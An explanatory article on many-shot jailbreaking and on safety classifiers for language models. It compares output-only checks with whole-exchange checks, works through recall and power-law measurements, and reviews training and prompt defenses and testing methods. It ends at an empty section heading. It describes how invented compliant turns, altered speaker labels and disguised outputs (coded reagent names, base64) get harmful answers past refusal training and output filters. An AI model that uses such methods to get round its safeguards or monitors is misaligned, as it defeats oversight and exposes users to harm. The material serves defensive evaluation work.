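# Output-only safety checks for language models: how examples in the prompt defeat them, and how checks that read the whole exchange compare

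## What a safety check reads and what examples in a prompt can change

A language model answers a question by continuing the text it is given. Companies that offer these models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon, but that training sometimes fails. Many companies therefore add a safety check, which is a separate classifier or a second model that decides whether an answer may reach the user. Some checks read only the answer, while others also read the conversation that led to it. Choosing between them becomes harder when a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant doing what it should refuse, because such examples can change both how often the model gives a harmful answer and what that answer looks like.

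### The text in front of the model

A model produces its answer from its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the prompt. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the weights of a deployed model as frozen, and adds that most designs lack an editable long-term memory. When a chatbot seems to remember an earlier remark, it is usually because the software around it has put the earlier conversation into the new prompt.

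Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* documents the interface through which other companies' software reaches the Claude models. By default, each request carries the full conversation history as a list of messages labeled "user" or "assistant". The same page notes that programmers may write the earlier assistant messages themselves. One ordinary reason to do this is to show the model what tone to use. The model keeps no transcript of its own, so it receives invented and real turns as the same kind of text. Newer Claude models reject a request whose last message is the beginning of an assistant's answer, which programmers call a prefill, but this restriction does not apply to invented turns earlier in the conversation.

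Invented turns have an effect because models pick up patterns from their prompts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested the model on tasks with no worked examples in the prompt, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The model generally performed better with more examples, even though its weights didn't change. Learning from the prompt in this way is called in-context learning, and each example is called a shot. In a translation example from the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt gives a few Chinese words with their English equivalents, then a new Chinese word, and the model supplies the English.

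A many-shot prompt replaces the translations with dozens to hundreds of harmful requests, each followed by an answer in which the assistant helps. These examples, or shots, set a pattern of compliance, and the user's real request comes last. Anthropic's account, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), treats the technique as a special case of in-context learning. In the underlying study, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that the attack failed with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256 on the tasks they tried with Claude 2.0. They also noted that the plain form of the attack requires API access, since ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert earlier turns.

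### Where a check can sit

An input check reads the prompt before the model answers. It can save the computation needed to generate an answer, and a prompt containing two hundred compliant turns is easy to notice. But an input check can't determine how the model will respond. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on about 6,000 prompts. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful answer from at least one model, and just 18 prompts drew one from all seven. The labels exaggerate the gap somewhat, because in two of the four source collections "malicious" meant an attempt to override a system's instructions rather than a request for something harmful.

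The same study tested five classifiers on the prompt alone and on the prompt with the answer. After further training on the study's data, four of the five had a precision of 0.46 to 0.49 on the prompt alone, so more than half of the exchanges they would have blocked were safe. With the answer added, precision rose to between 0.58 and 0.64. All five had trained on prompts with answers, so a classifier trained only on prompts might do better on the prompt alone. Mishra and colleagues did not test a classifier on the answer alone, which would be the most useful comparison here.

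An output-only check reads only the model's answer. The prompt can affect the check only by changing that answer, so two hundred invented turns in the prompt have no direct effect on it. However, the check also can't see the question. A whole-exchange check reads the answer together with the conversation before it. Anthropic now uses one, called an "exchange classifier", in place of separate checks on prompt and answer.

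A product's name is a poor guide to which kind of check it is. *Llama Guard* (2023) described itself as the first work to treat classifying prompts and classifying responses as two separate tasks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) defines the second task as deciding whether a response is unsafe *given the prompt*, which requires reading the whole exchange. In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), however, the guardrails that model providers sell compute a risk score from the output alone. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) calls its classifier an output guard, although the classifier also reads the user's prompt. The paper gives a convincing reason for including the prompt: whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends entirely on what the user asked for. Of the ten moderation systems in *RealHarm* (2025), some accepted a full conversation and others could take only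 one message at a time. Anyone choosing a check therefore has to find out which text the classifier receives.

A check that reads the prompt can end up judging the prompt and neglecting the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested for this by pairing a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. An early version of their guard, trained on the usual kind of data, handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Nearly every harmful answer in that data was harmful from its first word, so the guard could do well without reading the rest. The developers reported this figure themselves and later retrained the guard to correct this fault.

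### Counting a check's errors

Most checks produce a score and flag the answer if the score is above a threshold the operator sets. As an invented example, suppose a model has given 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, and the operator tries two thresholds.

| | Total | Flagged at the lower threshold | Flagged at the higher threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful answers | 100 | 95 | 80 |
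| Harmless answers | 9,900 | 99 | 10 |

Recall is the share of harmful answers that the check flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it flags. At the lower threshold, recall is 95% and the false-positive rate is 1%. Raising the threshold lowers both, to 80% and about 0.1%. A recall figure means little without its false-positive rate, because a check that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

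At the lower threshold, 99 of the 194 flags are mistakes despite a false-positive rate of only 1%, because harmless answers are so much more common than harmful ones. At that rate, a service with millions of users would refuse many harmless requests, so operators work at much lower rates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which described Anthropic's first system of this kind, reported that the system raised refusals by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. For later tests, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set their thresholds to produce a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. It makes sense to fix the false-positive rate first and then measure recall, because the number of wrongly refused users is usually an operator's main constraint.

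### How much harm gets through

A harmful request does damage only if two things happen: the model gives a harmful answer, and the check lets it pass. Let *n* be the number of examples in the prompt. Let H(n) be the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer from the model, and R(n) the check's recall on exactly those answers. The delivered harm, meaning the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer the check let through, is then

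D(n) = H(n) × (1 − R(n)).

The next figures are invented too. Without examples, a model gives a harmful answer to 0.5% of harmful requests (H), and the check catches 95% of those answers. Delivered harm is 0.5% × 0.05 = 0.025%. A many-shot prompt raises H to 60%. If recall stays at 95%, delivered harm rises to 3%. If recall also drops to 50%, delivered harm is 30%.

In the middle case, the check has the same recall as before but lets through 120 times as much harm, because the model sends it 120 times as many harmful answers. To get back to 0.025%, it would need a recall of about 99.96%. In the last case, recall falls from 95% to 50%, which multiplies the harm by another ten because the share of missed answers rises from 5% to 50%. A smaller drop can have the same effect when recall starts closer to 100%. For example, a fall from 99% to 90% also multiplies misses by ten.

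The formula holds only if R(n) is measured on the harmful answers that the model gives with *n* examples in its prompt. Neither recall on a standard test set nor a detection rate over all attempts can replace it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, came close to measuring R(n). They ran ten attacks against models with filters before and after them, and reported the model's rate of harmful answers separately from what the filters detected. But they divided detections by all harmful requests, including those the model had refused. By that method, a perfect output-only check would score 5% if the model refused 95 of 100 requests, because the check would correctly leave the refusals unflagged. Their pass rate also includes attempts that produced nothing harmful. With one attack on Llama-2-7B, the model gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests,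 but 41% of the attempts passed OpenAI's moderation filter at both stages, so at least 16% of all attempts passed without producing anything harmful.

There is even less evidence for many-shot prompts. No study found so far varies both the number of examples and what the check reads in a single experiment, so there is no measured pair of curves for H(n) and R(n) for directly comparing an output-only check with a whole-exchange one.

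### More harmful answers and less detectable ones

Some things follow from the definitions alone. An output-only check gives the same text the same score no matter what came before it. Write f(y) = 1 if the check flags answer *y* and 0 if it does not, and let q_n(y) be the share of the harmful answers, with *n* examples in the prompt, that consist of the text *y*. Then

R(n) = Σ q_n(y) × f(y), summed over all answers *y*.

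The number of examples appears only in q_n, so examples can lower an output-only check's recall only by changing which harmful answers the model gives. If they only turn refusals into plain compliance, the new answers are openly harmful, which is the kind the check was built to catch. H then rises and R stays roughly the same, though R may drift a little because the model may now answer questions on topics where the check was always weak.

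Recall falls substantially when the examples also change the form of the answer. A disguised output carries harmful content in a form that looks harmless. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who had a model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". Some disguises can be decoded without the conversation. As Cunningham and colleagues note, anyone who has the output can decode base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and an output-only check could in principle learn to do it.

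Harm that is recognisable only from the conversation is a harder problem for an output-only check, because more training on answers cannot solve it. Anil and colleagues happened to include an example in their yes/no questions that probe for malign traits such as psychopathy. The whole answer may be "Yes", which is alarming in reply to one question but harmless in reply to a thousand others. An output-only check must flag every such answer or none, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it will flag none.

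Examples in a prompt may change the form of a model's answers as well as how often it complies, but the best evidence in hand is indirect. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) gave four models prompts with 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples of compliance, and began every example answer with a fixed phrase. They measured separately whether a model complied with a new harmful request and whether it copied the phrase. Llama-3.1-8B copied the neutral opening "Answer:" in 86.9% of its refusals. When the opening promised help, Gemma-4-31B copied it in 52.1% of the answers where it complied and in 0.1% of its refusals. So a model can copy the form of the examples without complying, or comply without copying the form, and which of these happens depends on the model.

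This result does not show that examples can defeat a check. The copied phrases were innocuous, and Dai and Patel used a classifier only to tell refusals from compliance, so they have no recall figures for a safety check. A cheerful promise of help at the top of a harmful answer might even make the answer easier to flag. The disguises that Anthropic describes came from attackers' instructions to the model, and how well examples alone would teach them is an open question. The experiment does support measuring H(n) and R(n) separately. A steep rise in compliance is not evidence that the check has begun to fail, and a model that refuses almost everything may still give its few harmful answers in a form that the check misses.

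## Measuring how many examples it takes to change a model's answers

H(n) is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer after *n* examples. To measure it, a tester puts the same requests to a model repeatedly, adding more examples before them each time. Anil and colleagues did this in 2024, and most later work on many-shot prompts starts from their results. The models they tested are several generations old, so their percentages don't describe current models, but other researchers still use their methods and the curve they fitted.

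### The 2024 experiments

The study covered Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B, though most experiments used only Claude 2.0. The team generated its harmful examples with an internal model that follows instructions but was not trained to refuse.

The experiments used three kinds of task. The "malicious use cases" were requests that AI companies' usage policies forbid, in four categories: violence and hate, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The personality questions asked for a yes or no and tested for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. In the third task, the prompt contained examples of an assistant answering harmless questions, such as one about Cantonese opera, with insults. Only the malicious use cases resemble what operators usually mean by misuse, but the insults show that examples can make a model abuse a user who asked for nothing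 wrong.

The simpler of the study's two measures is the rate of harmful answers. For the malicious use cases, Claude 2.0 itself acted as the judge, after seeing about a dozen labeled examples, and decided whether each answer was a refusal. It was right about 98% of the time on 2,000 answers that people had labeled. These are the rates for Claude 2.0 as the target, in percent:

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
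|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The unrounded figures are all multiples of 1/256, so 0.4% probably represents a single answer. The judge errs about 2% of the time, so the entries up to 8 examples are indistinguishable from zero. Beyond that, the rates vary widely by topic. At 32 examples, the rate for deception is almost five times the rate for violence and hate, so this model doesn't "break" at one particular number of examples. The rates were still rising at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

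The other tasks needed fewer examples. The rate of insulting answers passed 50% at about 8 examples and 90% at 256. On the personality questions, around 128 examples were enough to make all five models adopt the harmful behavior almost every time. Some of the team also wrote separate code to repeat the attack on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 31% of the requests. The best technique HarmBench's developers had tried on this model reached 2%.

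### Likelihood as a second measure

Testers learn very little from counting harmful answers when a model gives almost none. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer, whether or not it ever did. The probability of an exact answer is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens, given the text before that token. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the natural logarithm of this product. An NLL of 0 means certainty, and each extra unit divides the probability by about 2.7. The team averaged the NLL over many questions, each paired with a harmful answer prepared in advance.

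For a yes/no question, the probability of the prepared answer is close to the rate of harmful answers, because there are only two likely answers. For a long answer, the probability is far lower than the rate, because the prepared text is only one of countless ways to word a harmful answer. NLLs on the malicious use cases reached several hundred, which puts the probability of any one prepared text below one in 10^100, even where the model complied with most requests.

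A fall in NLL on long answers is weaker evidence of compliance than the same fall on yes/no questions. The examples in the prompt and the prepared answer come from the same source, so a model that picks up the examples' style will assign the prepared answer a higher probability even if it has become no more likely to comply. Dai and Patel found that one model copied an opening phrase into most of its refusals, which shows that a model can pick up a style and still refuse.

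### The power law

When Anil and colleagues plotted average NLL against the number of examples, the points followed a power law on every task:

NLL(n) = C × n^(−a) + K.

C sets the height of the curve. If K is zero, C is the NLL with one example in the prompt, so a larger C means that the model starts out less likely to give the harmful answer. The exponent *a* sets how quickly the NLL falls as examples are added. K is a floor that the NLL approaches but never crosses, however many examples the prompt contains. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, where C sets the intercept and *a* sets the steepness.

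In an invented case with a one-word harmful answer, *C* = 8, *a* = 0.5 and *K* = 0. With one example, the NLL is 8 and the likelihood of the harmful answer is e^(−8), or about 0.03%. With 16 examples, the NLL is 8 divided by the square root of 16, or 2, and the likelihood is about 14%. With 256 examples, the NLL is 0.5 and the likelihood is about 61%. The next table adds two variants, one with *C* doubled and one with *a* halved.

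| Examples | C = 8, a = 0.5 | C = 16, a = 0.5 | C = 8, a = 0.25 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

Doubling C makes the model look far safer at one example, but the attacker needs only four times as many examples to get the same result, which moves the column down one row. In general, doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/a), which is 2² = 4 here. Halving *a* has no effect at one example, but the attacker then needs 65,536 examples instead of 256 to reach 61%. A positive K would limit the likelihood no matter how many examples the attacker used. With K = 1, it could never pass 37%.

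A test with few or no examples is therefore a poor measure of a model's resistance to many. Two models with the same score at one example can have very different scores at 256. For the same reason, Anil and colleagues judged defenses by whether they lowered *a* or raised K, and regarded a higher C as only delaying the attack's success.

The formula gives an infinite NLL at zero examples, so it can't describe the model's behavior without the attack. In an appendix, the team fitted a variant that replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted constant. This version stays finite at zero and matched the results of models of several sizes well, even with few examples, although an extra constant always makes a curve easier to fit. Because the NLL averages logarithms, e^(−NLL) is a geometric mean, and a few questions on which the model remains very unlikely to give a harmful answer can pull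 it well below the average rate of harmful answers.

The reason for the curve's shape is less certain. The team also found power laws on six harmless question-answering tests, and took this as some evidence that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning. If so, a defense that suppressed the effect entirely might also damage a model's ability to learn from useful examples. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different formula, which treats each example as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. The formula fitted GPT-2 models as accurately as existing laws did. It also predicted when examples in the prompt would bring back a behavior that the researchers had suppressed with fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. On the Bayesian view, training can make the harmful pattern seem improbable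 at the start without changing how much each example counts as evidence, so enough examples will outweigh the low starting probability.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, studied how two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, internally represent one fixed harmful question. As the number of harmful examples rose from 1 to 16, the representation moved step by step from the region where harmful questions normally fall to the region for harmless ones. The researchers argue that the examples act like a brief round of harmful fine-tuning, but this argument relies on a first-order approximation, so it is less certain than the measured drift.

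### What moves the curve

Anil and colleagues tested several sizes of model in the Claude 2.0 family and found that larger models learned faster from examples, with *a* rising with size. Even a small increase in *a* can make a large difference. In the invented case, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the number of examples needed for a 61% likelihood from 256 to about 102. The team worried that this trend would make future models easier to attack unless developers found a remedy.

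Changing the labels that mark who is speaking in the examples shifted C but left *a* about the same. If anything, the unusual labels helped the attack, possibly because safety training had used only the standard ones. An input check that looks for the standard labels could therefore miss a many-shot prompt that uses other labels and works just as well.

Examples on too narrow a topic could fail. For target questions about deception, examples drawn only from the discrimination category didn't work, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as a set that included it. In most other categories, leaving out the target's own topic weakened the attack, but its success rate still rose with the number of examples. An attacker therefore doesn't need examples of the kind of answer they want, which matters most for dangerous technical questions, where they may have none. Combining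 the examples with another published jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past safety training) raised the success rate further.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, dispute part of this account: they found that a mix of topics had no consistent advantage over a single topic. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and shuffled the order of the examples five times. They suggest the disagreement may come from their examples, which they took from public datasets instead of generating new ones.

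More surprisingly, hundreds of ordinary questions with ordinary answers raised the success rate as much as harmful examples did, and on the Llama models they raised it more. So did one example repeated many times, and meaningless filler text. When the team held the prompt's length fixed and varied the number of examples, the success rate depended on the length rather than on their number. They conclude that long prompts weaken safety training, whatever the prompts contain.

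That conclusion is probably too strong. The prompt also opened with an instruction that assigned the model a malicious role. With a safe instruction instead, the models resisted at most prompt lengths and gave way mainly near the maximum. The harmless padding may therefore have helped a jailbreak that was already in the prompt, whereas Anil and colleagues used no such instruction in their basic tests and relied on the examples alone. Both effects may be real, but a rise in harmful answers after 256 harmful examples doesn't by itself show that the model learned anything from their content. With the malicious instruction, the success rate also rose, fell and rose again as the prompt grew, so a power law fitted to a few points could have missed the pattern.

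### Training a model to resist

Anil and colleagues measured how the curve changed during two ordinary stages of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers, and in reinforcement learning, it learns from scores given to its own answers. Both raised the intercept but did not change the exponent. They then trained the model directly against the attack, using prompts that held up to 10 examples and ended in a harmless answer, and tested it with up to 30. Again, the trained model was safer at any given prompt length, but each further example reduced that safety at the same rate as before.

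A higher intercept still offers some protection. If a model accepts only short prompts, an attacker may run out of room before the attack succeeds, and one who needs four times as many examples must pay to process them. But context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, have grown a great deal, and combining the examples with another jailbreak can undo some of the protection.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a more hopeful result on Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 conversations, including ordinary chat and many-shot prompts that ended in a refusal or a polite answer. They also tested input sanitization, which strips out the special markers that separate speakers' turns, so that an attacker has to invent substitutes. Each measure flattened the slope on most of the four test sets, and fine-tuning often removed it.

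The model's actual answers changed greatly. With 48 examples on one set of harmful questions, two judge models rated 54% to 56% of the original model's answers appropriate, and 98% of the fine-tuned model's. On the insults, the figure rose from 3–4% to 97–100%. Sanitization alone was enough on three of the four sets but not on the insults. The side effects were small. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before, did as well on a task it could learn only from examples, and showed no significant change on a standard test of conversation. But in direct comparisons, the judges preferred the original model's replies in long ordinary conversations.

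Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to their training data, which included attacks with invented markers. Another possible reason is that they tested the model only at lengths it had already seen in training. Their training prompts contained up to 49 harmful questions or 65 insults, and their tests stopped at 48 examples. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, which is a harder test. The 2025 result shows that training can flatten the curve over the range it covers. Whether the curve stays flat beyond that range is unknown, and the model's 8,192-token window left no room for longer tests. On one of the four sets, the fine-tuned model's NLL was still falling at 48 examples, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the model would begin to fail on that set at roughly 256.

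### Defending with text in the prompt

An operator who can't retrain a model can still add text to what users send. Anil and colleagues compared two such defenses on Claude 2.0 against prompts with 205 harmful examples. Placing 20 examples of refusals before the user's prompt lowered the rate of harmful answers from 61% to 54%. Placing a warning before the prompt and a one-line reminder after it lowered the rate to 2%. The team describes these figures as results on deception in the main text, but describes 256 questions from all the categories in an appendix. The appendix is more likely to be right, since the undefended rates in the earlier table average about 59% at 205 examples, close to the 61% here. The team didn't measure how the warning affects ordinary conversations.

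The warning may have worked better than the refusal examples because of where it was placed. The refusals were only at the start, with 205 harmful examples between them and the question, while part of the warning came at the end. Chen and colleagues tested position directly, using a single refusal example and Llama-3.1-8B. The attack succeeded on 63.5% of HarmBench requests without a defense, 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end, after the user's question. Placing the refusal at the end barely changed how often the model turned down harmless requests (9.0% without it and 9.2% with it on one test set).

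The main table in that study gives 63.5% as the undefended result with 32 examples, but the discussion of longer prompts gives the same figure as the model's peak, with 64 examples, so the shot counts are uncertain. The comparison of positions doesn't depend on which count is correct, and it suggests that the weak 2024 result for refusal examples was at least partly due to their placement.

The same weakness affects system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator places at the start of every conversation. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) gave small models a system prompt about safety and inserted passages from public-domain books between it and a known jailbreak. The system prompt protected the models well when there was little or no padding. As the padding grew, it protected them less, until they did worse than with the same padding and no system prompt.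 Lowet and Kurzeja had expected some decline, because earlier work had found that models attend less to the system prompt as a conversation lengthens. That wouldn't explain why the models ended up doing worse with the system prompt than without it.

Lowet and Kurzeja padded their prompts with harmless prose and ended them with a fixed jailbreak, and none of their models had more than 8 billion parameters, so their results are indirect evidence about many-shot prompts on large models. The results do agree with what Chen and colleagues found about position. Small adjustments to the models' weights or internal activations, which act at every token, kept working at every length Lowet and Kurzeja tried. At the default strength, the version they recommend made the main test model refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests in two test sets chosen to provoke needless refusals.

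An operator who tests a defense only on short prompts may find it close to useless at the lengths many-shot attacks use. Text at the end of the prompt has held up better so far, but an attacker who knows about it can adapt. There are no public results for either the 2024 warning or the 2026 refusal example against an attacker who has adapted.

### What newer models do

Plain many-shot prompts appear to be much less effective against recent models from the large companies. Chen and colleagues report HarmBench success rates of about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with what they label 32 examples. With 256, the rates were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3, and both models still became more vulnerable as the number of examples increased. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for GPT-5.4 when harmful examples appear as ordinary questions and answers.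 That format comes from an earlier attack that used about 10 examples, so the rate may be higher with hundreds. The same harmful content, presented in another way, succeeded 58% of the time.

Reasoning at length before answering may give models some protection. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI ran many-shot attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models. The attacks tried to make the models give wrong answers to mathematics problems, for example by always answering 42. More reasoning generally made the attacks less successful, even though the models had no special training against them. Harmful requests are less clear-cut than arithmetic, which has one right answer. When the team used a different, automated attack on requests for harmful help, it often produced a wording that the model could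 answer without clearly breaking the rules, and more reasoning did not reliably stop the attack.

Examples that include images still affect current models. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that attack success rose steadily with the number of harmful examples on all seven models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. Success also rose with the proportion of examples that were harmful, and mixing in harmless examples kept it lower. This fits the Bayesian view, in which a harmless example counts as evidence against a harmful answer. It is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that harmless examples did as much damage as harmful ones. The difference between images and plain text, or the malicious role in the 2025 prompts, may explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested either explanation.

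No public study found so far gives rates of harmful answers for plain text examples, from none up to several hundred, on a model as recent as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. An operator who needs H(n) for such a model will have to measure it or ask the developer for it. The 2024 percentages can't be used instead, because they would probably exaggerate the danger from plain examples and don't cover the newer ways of presenting them.

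### Running the measurement

A tester should start with no examples, then use numbers that roughly double each time, up to the limit of the context window or the budget. Doubling spaces the points evenly on a logarithmic scale, where a power law is easiest to see. The success rate can fall as well as rise, so the tester should add points wherever neighboring results differ sharply. The tester should also record the number of tokens along with the number of examples, since Kim and colleagues found that length can matter more.

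The final questions should be the same at every prompt length. If the tester draws new ones each time, an easier set of questions at 64 examples can look like an effect of the examples. Anil and colleagues kept the final questions fixed and made each shorter prompt by cutting examples from the beginning of a longer one. This reduces noise, but it makes the results at different lengths depend on many of the same examples. Repeating the test with the examples in several orders shows how much that dependence matters.

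Every harmful many-shot prompt needs a harmless counterpart of the same length and layout, with ordinary questions and helpful answers in place of the harmful ones. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests when they stand alone, 12% after harmless examples and 40% after harmful ones. Length and format then add about 10 points, and the harmful content adds another 28. Without the harmless prompt for comparison, the tester would attribute all 38 points to the content. The split also matters for choosing a safeguard, because an input check that looks for harmful turns can't catch harmless padding.

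The test also needs a judge to decide which answers are harmful, and the judge's mistakes limit what the test can detect. If the judge is wrong 2% of the time, a measured rate of 1% is unreliable until a person has read the flagged answers. The error rate can be much higher on borderline material. When Ackerman and Panickssery had two models judge the insult test with sanitized input, one rated 27% of the untuned model's answers appropriate and the other 46%. Reading a sample of answers from every prompt length is the safest way to find out whether the judge gets worse as the prompts grow.

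Sampling can easily miss harmful answers when they are rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, 500 attempts will produce no harmful answers about 61% of the time. Finding none in 500 attempts rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.6%, and a lower rate may still matter on a service that receives many harmful requests. Likelihoods help because they can show that a harmful answer is becoming more probable well before one appears in a sample. They work best with short, fixed answers. For longer answers, the tester should check them against sampled rates at lengths where both are available. Some companies don't let outsiders read the probabilities, which is why Anil and colleagues left out Google DeepMind's models.

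A fitted curve also needs testing. The tester can fit it to the results for up to 64 examples, use it to predict the result for 256, and then run a prompt with 256 examples to check. If the prediction is wrong, the curve is not reliable for longer prompts either.

Testers need to sample answers as well as measure likelihoods, because they can measure a check's recall only on answers the model wrote. After 256 examples, the model may express the same content as a prepared answer in a form that the check fails to recognize, and testers can't detect this from the prepared answer alone. They should therefore save every harmful answer with its full prompt and the number of examples, and keep sampling at each number of examples until they have enough harmful answers to test a check.

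## Setting up a check that reads only the output

A check that reads only the output will miss harm that is apparent only from the rest of the conversation. Developers still have good reasons to build such checks. Anthropic used one, alongside a separate input check, in its first Constitutional Classifiers system.

### Why leave the prompt out

A check that never reads the prompt is harder to manipulate, because the attacker writes the prompt. For example, an instruction in the prompt telling classifiers to approve what follows never reaches the check. But the attacker can still influence the answer that the check reads, either by getting the model to repeat a passage or by asking for the answer in a form that the check's training data didn't cover.

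An output-only check also avoids the mistake of the early guard built by Lenin and colleagues, which judged the prompt and neglected the answer. It has less to read, too, because answers are usually much shorter than prompts. Sharma and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and found an average of 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. A check on the output alone would read about 3% of that text. A many-shot prompt can add tens of thousands of tokens to the input without lengthening the answer.

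Finally, the same check works with any prompt, so an operator can rewrite the system prompt or add documents to it without retraining the check. New attacks are mostly new ways of writing prompts, and the harmful answers they produce may look familiar even when the prompts don't. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this. Their output classifier did better on attacks that used techniques missing from its training data than on attacks that used familiar ones. They suggest that the new techniques changed only the prompts, so the answers were still familiar to the classifier. They also noticed that these attacks tended to make the model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious. If that is the main reason, the classifier would lose this advantage against a new attack that left the model's abilities intact.

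### How Anthropic's first output classifier worked

The team began with written rules, which it called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the rules listed forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry and common medications. When the team left out the training data based on the permitted list, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same false-positive limits.

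A model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote questions on each subject, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed accidental refusals, which would have taught the classifier that a refusal is harmful. The team then created more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones and applying known jailbreak techniques. Because the rules were in plain language, the team could add a subject and generate new data without collecting examples by hand.

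The output classifier was itself a language model, with a small added layer that produced a score after every token. Let p_t be its estimate, after the first *t* tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful. Let *y* be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training reduced the quantity

L = λ × L_text − Σ [y log p_t + (1 − y) log(1 − p_t)], summed over every position *t*.

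The sum penalizes wrong estimates, most heavily when they are confident. L_text is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. It helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

The label *y* is the same at every position, so the classifier has to predict from a partial answer whether the full answer will be harmful. If 2% of the training answers with a certain opening are harmful, the best score at that point is 0.02, and it should rise only when the text becomes more specific. Lenin and colleagues instead trained their guard to treat tokens before the harmful passage as safe and tokens from its start onward as unsafe. Their guard therefore learns where the harm begins, whereas Anthropic's can in principle stop an answer before the harm appears.

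If a score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. With a threshold of 0.9 and successive scores of 0.03, 0.10, 0.55 and 0.92 (invented figures), the answer would end at the fourth token, even if the rest would have been harmless. The highest score so far therefore determines whether the system stops the answer. Training on that maximum alone can be unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token. The team started with the individual scores and shifted gradually to the maximum, finishing three-quarters of the way through training.

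This design was slightly less accurate on outputs than a version that gave its verdict as the next word of a text, as language models normally do. The team chose the added layer anyway because it made scoring an answer simpler while the user was reading it.

### What the input classifier had to cover

Sharma and colleagues knew that an attacker could disguise an answer, so they trained the input classifier to block any prompt that tried to set up a code or make the answer unintelligible without the prompt, as well as harmful requests. That left the output classifier mainly to detect answers that were harmful when read alone.

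This works only if the input classifier can recognize a disguise from the prompt alone. That may be easy when the prompt openly defines a code and harder when the substitute words look ordinary. A many-shot prompt could also demonstrate a code through examples without stating it, and the paper gives no separate results for that case. Cunningham and colleagues later found faults in this arrangement and moved to an exchange classifier.

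### What the original evaluation measured

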